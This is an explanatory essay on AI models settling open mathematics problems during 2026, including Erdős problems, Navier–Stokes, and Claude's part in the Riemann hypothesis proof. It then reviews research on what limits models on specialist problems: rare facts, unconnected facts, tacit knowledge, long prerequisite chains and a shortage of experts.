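Gowers compares the disproof with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have between them. Guth and Katz came within a small factor of settling it, using tools that nobody had expected in that field and that mathematicians later used to solve many other problems. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed quite a few more hints to find their proof than to find the disproof, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the question. The disproof hasn't given geometers tools of that kind. Bloom thinks its main lesson is that number theory is far more relevant to such problems than people suspected.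 He, Sawin and two colleagues soon used a similar construction to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products.

The hint measure is still a sketch, and Gowers says that he is "speculating wildly" in applying it. The length of the list depends on which experts we have in mind and on what they consider an exercise. The list is also hard to write without knowing the solution, so we can't use the measure to predict which open problems are within reach. But it does lead to a testable conjecture that models in the spring of 2026 had an advantage on problems whose solutions need few hints, but perhaps not on problems that need many. The advantage would come from how much the models know and from the fact that they can spend time on unlikely ideas.

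Gowers didn't expect that limit to last. He saw no obvious sign that the model searched through possible ideas less efficiently than people do. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

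## Have later solutions needed ideas that were not in the literature?

Gowers turned out to be right within half a year. By the end of November 2026, models had settled a question about fluids that carries a million-dollar prize, and a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The solutions vary a lot in how much of them was already in the literature, and nobody can yet say for certain how much of the Riemann hypothesis proof was.

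### A different first step

Erdős problem 1196, which an OpenAI model solved in the spring of 2026, needed no new tools. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. The conjecture was that if every member of a primitive set is larger than x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows.

In 1935 Erdős bounded such sums by assigning each number a a share of the whole numbers, made up of certain multiples of a, so that no two shares overlap. Together the shares can't exceed all the whole numbers, but converting them back into 1/(a log a) loosens the bound by a factor of about 1.78. Later researchers started with the same step and reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it.

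The model's proof has a different starting point, and we can read it as a random walk down from very large numbers. From n, the walk moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n for each divisor q of n, where the von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of the prime p and zero otherwise. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 or to 3 with a probability of 28% each, and to 4 with a probability of 44%. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so a walk visits at most one member of a primitive set. If the starting number is large enough and suitably chosen, the walk visits a given number a with a probability close to 1/(a log a). The sum of 1/(a log a) over the members of a primitive set is therefore at most about 1.

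Number theorists have used Λ for more than a century, but using it at the very start was new. Earlier solvers had followed Erdős at that step.

### The results of July and August

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is cut, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that the model was prompted to spend at least eight hours before giving up and produced a proof after one hour.

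Later that month Claude Fable, working alone, disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample is easy to check, because you only have to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place.

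Sometimes the literature hindered the search. Quanta Magazine describes an object that mathematicians had struggled to find, arguably because an influential 1996 paper claimed that it couldn't exist. An AI found it, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

One of OpenAI's ten results of 1 August extended the work of the computer scientist Henry Yuen. It concerns games in which a referee sends a question to each of two players, who can't communicate and win if their answers fit together. Suppose they can win at most 90% of the time. If the referee plays n rounds at once, each player sees all n questions and can coordinate answers across rounds, so the chance of winning every round may exceed 0.9ⁿ. Ran Raz proved that the chance still falls exponentially. Yuen spent years on the harder version, in which the players share entangled quantum particles, and proved in 2016 that the chance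 falls at least polynomially. For 1,000 rounds, a bound of 1/n is one in a thousand, whereas 0.9ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

The model proved exponential decay for the quantum version. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and gets past its limits with techniques that specialists in operator theory and functional analysis probably know between them. Yuen could imagine checking the calculations in an afternoon, but found no explanation of why somebody would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. OpenAI's summary of the reasoning doesn't explain this either, because it goes straight from the problem to the key construction. The starting point and probably the tools were therefore already known, but the choice of tools is still unexplained.

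### The debt behind the Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force such as gravity. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time. The official statement allows four kinds of answer. A and B are proofs that this never happens without an outside force, and C and D are proofs that it can happen under a smooth one.

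If a force f is allowed, it is easy to write down a flow u that blows up, because one can choose almost any such u and set f to whatever balances the equation. But f then usually becomes infinite too, so the force itself introduces the infinity. The solution needs a flow whose terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a combined flow that became singular. But the combined force was rough. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent most of a year using several language models to extend this work. On 7 September they announced blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid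 without viscosity, and for two related systems. The next day OpenAI announced a proof of versions C and D for Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of an internal model, working as agents that could message one another, found the proof in 88 hours. People gave the four versions to separate groups of agents and added easier problems, including the Euler problem with no force. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. People also used OpenAI's coding tool to pass the best insights from one group to the others. These steps did a lot to direct the search, but none was a mathematical idea of the kind Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had.

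OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make someone spend millions of dollars searching for it. Such a rumour is a short hint in Gowers's terms.

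Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had leaked. He argued that hardly anyone else was working with smooth forces, and that a model given only the problem statement wouldn't choose that route within days. He had also put all the pair's drafts into OpenAI's software, and got no answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on them. But he said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and wasn't accusing it of doing so.

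The choice of route is weak evidence of a leak, because versions C and D specify a smooth force and OpenAI had assigned agents to both. The method is more suggestive, because Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's, although its Euler proof used totally different means. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers could explain the similarity, since the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve the model.

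The basic strategy came from people. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The models contributed the step from a rough force to a smooth one, which had been the obstacle to winning the prize.

### A strip without zeros

The Riemann zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s. The values of s where it equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β causes an error of about x^β in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero has real part ½, except those at negative even numbers, which hardly affect the error. If he was right, the error is as small as it can be.

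Models worked towards this in stages. Anthropic reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but drew on decades of earlier research to raise the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to what appears to be Anthropic's log of that run, the model dropped most of the original plan. The instructions suggested bounding the number of zeros that violate the hypothesis by counting the minus signs in a sum of squares. Within an hour, the model decided that this would not work. About an hour and a half later, it tried counting the plus signs instead and got a bound of one half. It then listed reasons the result might be wrong, the first of which was that it seemed too strong to be new.

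OpenAI's October release included a theorem that mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. As *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) summarises it, neither the zeta function nor any function in two large related families has a zero with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width next to the line where the real part is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to 10²⁴ to about 10²¹, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

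The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would have to. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn, who pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a person who proved the hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff guided the model, since this was the result that didn't come from the company's standard procedure.

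Within weeks, people could build on the proof. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gives another version that uses the Gaussian integers. Its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. It derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis. That version concerns how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. André Weil had already proved it, but Stepanov's argument was more elementary.

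Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so this limits the number of solutions. The limit becomes much better if the polynomial has a zero of high multiplicity at each one, as x³ has a triple zero at x = 0. With N solutions and multiplicity M,

N × M ≤ D.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 allows up to 1,000 solutions, but at most 100 if every zero has multiplicity 10.

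The method uses derivatives to check multiplicity, because at a triple zero the first two derivatives are also zero. It fails at this step for Riemann's original problem, which is about ordinary whole numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate a number such as 12 in a useful way.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of what happened next. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a toy setting, one of them new and, in his word, "shocking". He doesn't explain them for outsiders, but one seems to be Stepanov's multiplicity and the other a surprisingly simple proof of the results of Weil and Pierre Deligne in finite number systems, using Fourier analysis and little more than the signs of certain terms.

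To carry these ideas over to the whole numbers, Alpöge and Claude turned to automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that encode facts about numbers. A theta lift converts an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into a form for another group. They planned to chain these lifts together, with each lift standing in for one more degree of multiplicity. To handle the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to X, which counts primes with suitable weights, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million.

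Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. It resembles the unit distance proof, which also succeeded by letting a number grow without limit where earlier attempts had kept it bounded.

The literature that the proof started from included work that another company's model had produced only six weeks earlier. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's release, in which he recognised one argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and ends on 16 November.

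### What the human contributed

Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude did most of the technical work. As a student he had secretly planned to attack the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He found the toy setting and guided Claude to a comparable situation for the whole numbers. Once they had achieved a multiplicity of two, he was sure they would succeed. But by then he had little command of the automorphic forms involved, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

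This account is one participant's memory of six hectic weeks. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that in the parts where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the solution required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that, as far as he can tell, current AI couldn't have found it alone. There is some evidence for this. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August, and OpenAI's agents, which tried all the open Millennium problems in September, solved only Navier–Stokes. But the August model was older, and OpenAI moved its agents away from the other problems after the Euler result, so neither attempt was a thorough test of what a model could do by November.

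Two days after the release, Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. Hardly anyone could have known by then. His claim also seems to conflict with Alpöge's description of new ideas in the toy setting, though some of those ideas may have been Alpöge's own.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) at first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf. When a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound passive, Persiflage agreed and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. It is hard to judge partly because Alpöge works at Anthropic, so outsiders can't separate his skill in using models from his access to better models and more computing.

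### A proof that few people can read

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file passed Lean's checks and that a second, independently written checker accepted everything the main theorems depend on. The proof covers the zeta function and a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

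Much of that length was unnecessary. Alpöge had said that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus cited that figure when he called the proof inelegant. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted the number was a joke. He said the real length was about 60,000 pages and bet that most of them would turn out to be superfluous. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines.

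The best guide to the argument so far is a 265-page draft on Rubinstein's site, which he wrote with three AI tools. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then breaks the main inequality into thirteen statements in classical language. The draft doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers can't verify the central part of the argument from it, but the proof's correctness isn't in doubt because Lean has checked all of it.

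Other specialists are working through the proof too. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. Persiflage thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof couldn't exist unless its author understood it.

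The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Conrad in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that people should be able to share, follow and learn from a proof, and that a formal proof nobody can read gives only certainty. Historically, a proof came with the ideas that explained why the theorem was true, and other mathematicians could use those ideas elsewhere.

This is a fair description of the Riemann proof in its first weeks, but it is too strong as a claim about AI proofs in general. Number theorists had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks and the unit distance proof within days. But readability matters for judging originality. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the others, but only a person who understands the steps can recognise which are new.

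### The December results

Two more results came on 2 December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of matrices. A square matrix of complex numbers always maps some line into itself (the line along an eigenvector). The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the standard setting of quantum mechanics, must also map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that doesn't. Per Enflo and Charles Read built such operators on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space decades ago, and it is too early to say how much the new example owes to theirs.

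Google DeepMind's result concerns the ideal classes that made the unit distance proof difficult. The ideal classes of a number system form a group, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra conjectured how often each possible group occurs. A team of AI agents guided by the number theorist Carlo Pagano proved one case of the conjecture.

### Beyond counterexamples

After the unit distance result in May, one could reasonably expect models to do best at finding counterexamples and short, clever arguments. Several later successes fit that expectation. The Jacobian, Navier–Stokes and invariant subspace results are all counterexamples, and the solution to problem 1196 is a short argument with an unusual beginning.

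The two zeta function theorems fit much less well. Each concerns infinitely many zeros, so no single lucky construction could have settled it. The Riemann proof is also long, at 76,000 lines. But a long proof can still need few hints if experts could fill in most of it themselves. Specialists could roughly test this by trying to prove Rubinstein's thirteen statements without consulting the Lean code. If they succeed, the proof is closer to existing ideas than its length suggests.

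The results that experts have analyzed so far mostly combine known tools in ways that nobody had tried. This was enough to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is much more than most mathematicians expected from such combinations. The best candidate for an idea that was not in the literature is the long chain of theta lifts, which few people can yet judge.

Some people now apply a different standard. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) writes that less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told him AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts. He points out that a question takes years to acquire that kind of prestige, and models have been capable of independent mathematical research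 for less than a year.

That meets the colleague's demand for a famous question, but leaves open whether models can choose good questions. People picked nearly all the problems described here. The clearest exception is the August result on the zeros of the zeta function, where Claude produced a different theorem from the one Anthropic had asked for.

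## What limits models on problems that need deep specialist knowledge?

The depth of specialist knowledge a problem needs doesn't by itself explain where models fail. Models have used class field towers and theta lifts, which are among the most specialised tools in mathematics, in proofs that experts had failed to find. Yet the best model solves only about a third of *CritPt*, a set of physics research problems that physicists wrote at the level of a beginning researcher.

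Several other things might limit models on these problems, and each calls for a different remedy. A fact may be too rare in the training data, or the model may know two facts without connecting them. Practitioners may never have written down what they know. A result may depend on a long chain of earlier ones, and a field may have too few experts to write training problems and check answers.

### Rare facts

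Training changes a model's weights a little each time a fact appears, so a fact that appears once affects them much less than one that appears thousands of times. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by searching the training data of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

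People who were given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second version did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents made the difference. They estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions from memory.

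Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested rarer material. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and used software to check whether the references were real. The quality of the references roughly followed the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

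where P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. For the 16 models in the main analysis, size and topic explained 60% of the variation in quality.

In the middle of the curve, ten times as many publications on a topic raised the quality score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in most model families. Moving to a topic with a thousandth of the literature therefore lowered a model's score about as much as shrinking the model to a twelfth of its size.

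Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores far more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and a weakly stored one gets lost in the interference from the others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so halving the interference takes four times as many dimensions. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

A model can also have a fact in its weights and fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue. Then they asked about the same fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they didn't reason first, they couldn't reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of them.

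The results for Gemini 3 Pro show that rare facts are mostly hard to recall, not absent:

| | Least-read fifth of pages | Most-read fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 63% | 85% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83% | 96% |

None of these questions needs several steps of logic, so reasoning seems to help mainly by letting a model recall a fact it has stored. Across the models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled immediately, and far fewer of those that weren't stored.

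The forecast of a quadrillion parameters now looks too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia. But companies probably give Wikipedia a lot of weight in training, and even its least-read pages are more prominent than a lemma in an old conference volume. Retrieval is the obvious remedy for such obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that it made models depend much less on how often a fact had appeared in training, but the model still needs to know what to search for.

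### Facts that a model knows but doesn't connect

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested it on 1,000 celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, which it could often recall in the order they were worded but almost never in reverse. Lampinen and colleagues took their made-up celebrities from this study, and their test showed that the problem largely disappears when the facts are in the prompt.

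Changing the training data can help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Reasoning before answering also helps. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but the gap shrank to two percentage points when it could reason first. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise links that they had trouble producing.

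Two-step questions resemble research more closely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained GPT-4o and three smaller models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. All four models learned the separate facts. They could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

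To answer immediately, a network has to identify Hay in an earlier layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the network found the linking fact, but its later layers often didn't use it. Balesni and colleagues trained the first kind of fact into early layers and the second into later ones, but this didn't help. The models did join the facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when they had learned one of them in pre-training.

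In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice could teach models the general skill of combining facts. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97% of single-fact questions but almost no two-step ones, such as when somebody's friend was born. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy to as much as 78% on new questions about those people, but accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for everybody else. The models had apparently learned shortcuts for particular people instead of a general method.

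None of those models had more than 774 million parameters, but somewhat larger ones can struggle too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a two-step question about birth years with all the facts in the prompt. The best reached about 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%.

Leading models are now much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) When answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be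 slightly too high, because there is no official way to turn off its reasoning and the workaround may not always have stopped it.

A model that can reason in writing doesn't need to do any of this silently. It can write down "Hay" and then look up Hay. But the model can tell which link to look for from the question about Russ's spouse, and it usually can't tell this from an open problem. Somebody who asks what might help people with Raynaud's disease hasn't mentioned the viscosity of blood. The model has to think of that link itself, and a long chain of thought gives it many chances to do so. For current models, I would therefore treat failure to connect facts as a matter of how much computation they use more than a fixed limit.

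### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Neither reasoning nor retrieval helps if the knowledge isn't in any text. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, or know-how that they can't fully put into words. In the same way, people can recognise a face in a crowd without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins defines tacit knowledge more broadly, to include things that scientists could write down but haven't.

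Collins's best-known case is a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half of that. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the laboratories that tried to copy it. The laser suited the study because it was small and fairly cheap, and it was easy to tell whether a copy worked, since it either produced a beam or didn't. Anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

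Everyone who worked only from published articles failed. Collins describes one reason in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance and resists the sudden rush of current that the laser needs. Circuit diagrams don't show wire length, so people naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. Those who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up next to the electrode.

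Once somebody has noticed this detail, it fits in a sentence. That sentence is now on the web, where a model can learn it. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, separates such cases from harder ones by asking why the knowledge stays unwritten:

- Researchers keep a trick to themselves, or the journal has no room for it.
- The writer doesn't realise that a detail needs explaining, and the reader doesn't know to ask.
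- Words and pictures can't convey it, but someone can show it.
- The experimenter has a habit that matters and doesn't know that it matters.
- People have an ability without knowing how it works, like speaking their native language grammatically.

The paper's main example is measuring the Q of a sapphire crystal, a number that describes how long the crystal keeps vibrating. Until 1999, nobody in the West had got a value above about 5 × 10⁷, although physicists in Moscow had reported values up to 4 × 10⁸ about 20 years earlier. A group in Glasgow succeeded only after visiting Moscow and twice having a Russian physicist work in their laboratory.

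Much of what they learned from their visitor was patience. They would have accepted a value after getting the same result several times in a morning, but he kept making tiny changes for days. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. A diagram in one of the Moscow group's publications showed the short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a simplified sketch.

Language models are evidence that machines can sometimes learn even the last item on Collins's list, which sounds the most hopeless for them. Models learned to write grammatical sentences from examples, although nobody has written out all the rules. In the 1974 paper, Collins argues that even algebra rests on tacit rules, such as the rule that *x* means the same in chalk as in print. Models have evidently learned those too. To learn such a skill, they need a record of people using it. Every published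 proof is such a record for mathematics, but there is far less of a record of people adjusting wires and threads.

According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins later argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, and that individuals draw on it through contact with others. If that is right, a model trained on text has access to part of the record a society leaves, but doesn't take part in the exchanges that maintain this knowledge.

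### Long chains of prerequisites

A specialist result often depends on dozens of earlier ones, each with its own definitions. Such a long chain is much more likely to fail without a verifier. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 200-step argument will be right only about 13% of the time. If a verifier rejects each wrong step immediately, the model can retry that step, and it needs about 202 attempts in total.

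Lean provides such a checker, but a model has to rebuild any standard result missing from Lean's main library, Mathlib. Some conjectures can't be stated without defining objects that Mathlib lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom could include an Erdős problem in their benchmark only if it could be stated using Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. That requirement leaves out some of the fields with the longest chains.

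The need for specialist knowledge may also affect which problems models solve. Two of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled on that benchmark turned out to need few prerequisites. One of them, problem 1, asks about sets of whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different sum, such as the powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra used a sequence of matrices and linear algebra to show that it can be as small as one likes.

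The other is problem 74, about networks in which two colours are nearly enough to give any two linked points different colours. In any piece with n points, two colours are enough after removing a few links, up to a limit that grows with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that however slowly this limit grows, the whole network could still need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the limit grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary.

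Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Riemann proof shows that a model can handle far longer chains when an expert guides it and spending isn't capped at $300 per problem.

### Too few experts

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers requires many problems with known answers. School mathematics has plenty, but in a narrow specialty perhaps a dozen people could write suitable ones, and they have other work to do.

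Problems that need specialist knowledge take experts a long time to prepare. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) presents 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists based on their own unpublished research and divided into 190 smaller tasks. According to Epoch AI, each challenge took an average of more than 40 hours of expert review. That comes to over 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and the set would still be tiny as training data. The work did make automatic marking possible, because each answer is in a form that a program can check, such as a formula, a list of numbers or a Python function.

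When no program can grade the answers, experts have to return to do it, as the referees of First Proof did. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this work must be repeated for every new system. Programs written to check specific problems can also be unreliable. Epoch AI has another collection of open problems, each with its own checker, and in July 2026 it removed two because their checkers might have missed correct solutions.

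Formal mathematics needs much less expert time, because one proof checker works for every branch and people have to check only the statements. For Bloom's 68 conjectures, contributors to a public library had already written 50 of the statements. Software produced the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. A model can therefore get the same kind of feedback in a branch with five living experts as in a popular one, once the definitions are in Lean.

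This argument is based on cost. Measuring how much a shortage of experts holds models back would require an experiment, such as training copies of one model on different numbers of expert problems from the same field.

### Missing knowledge or missing skill?

To find out why a model failed at a specialist problem, researchers can retest it with the right documents, and then again after training it on the field. If the documents are enough, the model lacked knowledge. If only the training helps, it probably lacked practice at using what it knew.

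Missing information limits models more on some tests than on others. On quiz questions about rare facts, documents help a lot. On the OEIS conjectures, a large collection of mathematics papers made no difference, so most of the failures there were probably not due to missing papers. On *CL-bench*, the test built on invented and altered material, models needed the documents but still failed most of the tasks with them, so missing information was only part of the problem.

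The effect of training is harder to interpret because training supplies facts and practice together. Karmim and colleagues separated the two using invented biographies. Their training data included every fact about every person but combined the facts for only some people. The models still failed on the others, so a lack of facts can't explain the failure.

Results from giving a model documents can also mislead, because a document may help the model recall a fact it had already learned instead of supplying a new one. In the Wikipedia test, a passage that stopped before the answer often let the model recall a fact that it couldn't produce from a plain question. A careful comparison would therefore include on-topic documents that don't contain the answer.

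*CritPt* would be a good place to try this. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original version, with 35.7%. The same model scored 32.9% with a lower reasoning setting and 35.4% with the highest. The top two of these scores differ by less than one problem out of 70, so longer reasoning had more or less stopped helping.

The score doesn't show what the model lacked. The model worked without tools, so some of its failures may have been slips in long calculations. CritPt v2, a revised version that lets models run code, would help separate those slips from mistakes in the physics. Researchers could then give the same model the papers that a beginner in each specialty would read, to see how many of the remaining failures came from missing knowledge.

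The most familiar test for biology and chemistry is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult questions and also covers physics. People with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored only 34% even with access to the web, which did not make up for their lack of training. Leading models have now largely solved this benchmark, so a high score no longer distinguishes one from another.

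*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three other widely used tests from an earlier version of its main index because the best models had largely mastered them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index includes the harder part of CritPt v2 and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks from the life sciences, physics, mathematics and other fields. Each task has its own automatic tests.

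### Does depth matter?

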